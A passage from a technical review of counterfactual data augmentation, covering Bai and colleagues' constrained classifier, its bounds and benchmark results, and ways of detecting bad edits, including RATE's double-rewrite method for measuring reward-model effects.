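Each perfect pair thus rules out one direction in which the classifier could use spurious information. If the environments differ along m spurious directions, m pairs with independent differences are enough, because a θ at right angles to all m differences is also at right angles to every combination of them. But twenty pairs that differ only in brightness would rule out only one direction. For the clinical notes, this method would need one perfect pair for each independent dimension of writing style, instead of billions of rewrites.

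When the edits are noisy, requiring exactly equal scores within each pair can make the classifier useless. Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and the differences within three pairs are (0.1, 2), (−0.1, 3) and (0.05, −2.5). The edits should have left the core feature unchanged, but they changed it slightly. Equal scores require θ to be orthogonal to all three differences, which is true only of θ = 0, and that classifier gives every input the same score.

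Bai and colleagues therefore put the differences side by side in a matrix and calculate its *singular value decomposition*, which finds the directions along which the differences are largest. They keep the r strongest directions as the columns of a matrix Q̃ᵣ and solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\ell(\theta^{\top}x,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{\top}\tilde{Q}_r = 0$$

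In the example with r = 1, the strongest direction is almost the same as that of the spurious feature. The classifier can still use the core feature and gives the spurious one only about 1% as much weight. The constraint depends on the direction of a difference, not its length, so without other noise, a partial edit is as useful as a complete one.

Their Theorem 1 limits the loss in a new environment. It assumes that the inputs are a linear function of hidden variables, and that environments differ only in variables that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly. For logistic regression, it comes to

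$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell]+\lVert\theta\rVert\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\text{dist}^2+\lambda_{s+1}}$$

Here λ₁, λ₂, … measure how far the inputs shift along each main spurious direction, in decreasing order. The number s is the smaller of r and m, and dist measures the angle between the estimated and true spurious directions, from 0 for perfect agreement to 1. In ordinary training, r = 0 and the extra term is ‖θ‖√λ₁, which grows without limit as the shift grows. With perfect pairs and r = m, the extra term is zero.

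If r is too small, the classifier can still use some spurious directions, and λₛ₊₁ measures the largest shift that remains. If r is too large, the constraint also removes core features and the training loss rises.

A corollary shows the effect of noise. Let ε be the matrix of errors in the differences, ‖ε‖ its strength in the worst direction, and σₛ the strength of the s-th direction in the perfect differences. Then

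$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell]+\lVert\theta\rVert\left(\frac{2\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sigma_s-\sigma_{s+1}}\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert+\sqrt{\lambda_{s+1}}\right)$$

With r = m, both σₛ₊₁ and λₛ₊₁ are zero. If the noise is a tenth as strong as the weakest spurious direction, the extra term is a fifth of what it is for an ordinary classifier with weights of the same size. The noise must be no more than about 29% of σₛ − σₛ₊₁. The paper states this condition for σ₁ instead of the noise, but this is presumably a misprint, since σ₁ is the largest σ value and could never meet the condition. The perfect differences must also cover every spurious direction, so if the pairs never vary the watermark, the corollary gives no protection against watermarks.

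In a simulation with 100 variables, 20 of which were spurious, 20 perfect pairs were enough to reach the best possible accuracy. With 100 slightly noisy pairs, accuracy in the new environment was highest when r was about 20. Accuracy in the training environment fell steadily as r rose, so choosing r by ordinary validation may result in a value that is too low.

### Coloured digits and Waterbirds

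Bai and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on features from CLIP. In their coloured digits, the core feature can predict the label at most 75% of the time, and colour predicts it better in training but mostly points to the wrong label in the test. The table compares their method with MatchDG, an earlier method that makes the representations of paired examples similar:

| Pairs | Coloured digits: MatchDG | Coloured digits: Bai and colleagues | Waterbirds, worst group: MatchDG | Waterbirds, worst group: Bai and colleagues |
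|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 17.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| Most similar pictures | 21.7% | 64.9% | 41.1% | 52.1% |
| Approximate counterfactuals | 18.1% | 69.3% | 53.6% | 81.2% |

Ordinary training scored 9.3% on the digits and 78.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds. Noisy counterfactual matching raised accuracy on the digits by 60 points to 69.3%, close to the 73.0% of a classifier trained on the test environment. But LISA, which blends training examples, also scored 69.3%.

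The gain on Waterbirds was only three points, and accuracy on data like the training set fell from 88.5% to 86.4%. Roder and Schweighofer's pasting method reached about 93% accuracy on the worst group, but it edited far more pictures. Bai and colleagues used only 240 birds on unusual backgrounds, each matched with a picture from the common groups.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was far below that of ordinary training when pairs of similar pictures replaced the counterfactual pairs. Two similar pictures can show different birds, so the constraint removes features that the classifier needs. MatchDG did much worse than ordinary training even with the counterfactual pairs, so a method's tolerance for noise matters as well as the quality of its pairs.

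Bai and colleagues chose settings such as r using data like the training set. When they used test data instead, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.4% on the digits and from 81.2% to about 86% on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, choosing r well therefore raises accuracy more than the method's total gain over ordinary training, but in practice nobody has data from the new environment to choose it with.

### Finding and repairing bad edits

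Feder and colleagues suggest *two-sample tests*, which check whether two sets of examples could come from the same distribution. Here the sets are generated notes in the style of caregiver c and c's real notes about patients with similar records. A simple version trains a classifier to tell the two apart. If its accuracy is a on new notes, with equal numbers of each kind, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1. Kaushik and colleagues' linear classifier distinguished human rewrites from original film reviews with 67.4% accuracy, which implies a distance of at least about 0.35.

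These tests can detect partial edits, traces and invented facts, and comparing notes with the same label can reveal label errors. They can't detect a hidden common cause, as the example of the severely ill patients shows. They also need real notes by caregiver c about each kind of patient, so they don't work for combinations that never occur in the data. A failed test also doesn't show whether the difference matters, since a double space is as easy to detect as an invented diagnosis.

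The usual filter for removing individual edits is a classifier trained on the original data, which is least reliable on the unusual examples that augmentation is meant to add. *Improving Robustness through Pairwise Generative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* therefore trains a separate label checker, which predicts the new label from the original text, the original label and the edited text. The checker can learn from a few labeled pairs that adding "supposed to be" reverses a compliment. With people labeling only about 10% of the edits, errors on film, Amazon and Yelp reviews fell by 14% to 21%, about as much as when people labeled them all. The checker may still fail on kinds of edit that are missing from its examples, and it doesn't check for traces.

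People can catch wrong labels and altered core features. The work on counterfactual knowledge distillation used a teacher's judgments for this purpose. But people may overlook a missing toe, and they can't see statistical patterns in pixels. They may also mistake an unwanted change for an improvement, as when a language model corrects spelling while making the intended edit.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) cancel changes of this last kind when measuring how an attribute of a text affects its score from a reward model. Comparing each text with a rewritten version would also measure the effect of the corrected spelling. They therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites. Both have correct spelling, so the difference in scores should reflect only the attribute.

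To test this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the reward model's score, but typos lower it. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. As they added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

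The method provably works under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. If a language model makes reviews longer when it turns them positive but not when it turns them negative, the extra length will not cancel out.

The same idea might help in training. If the training set contained rewrites of rewrites in place of the originals, every example would carry the editor's trace, so the model could no longer use the trace to tell which examples had the old correlation. Reber and colleagues did not train classifiers this way. The model would also never see unedited text, and Qraitem and colleagues' results for training only on generated pictures suggest that this could hurt performance unless the model is then trained on real data.

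Double rewriting also tests the editor. If an edit changes only the attribute, reversing it should restore the original distribution of scores. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of chatbot answers and then change it back, but the original distribution didn't return, so GPT-4o must have altered something else. An editor can also pass this test and still be wrong. For example, a program might turn a woman into a man whenever it makes her older, then restore every picture by reversing both changes when it makes the person younger.
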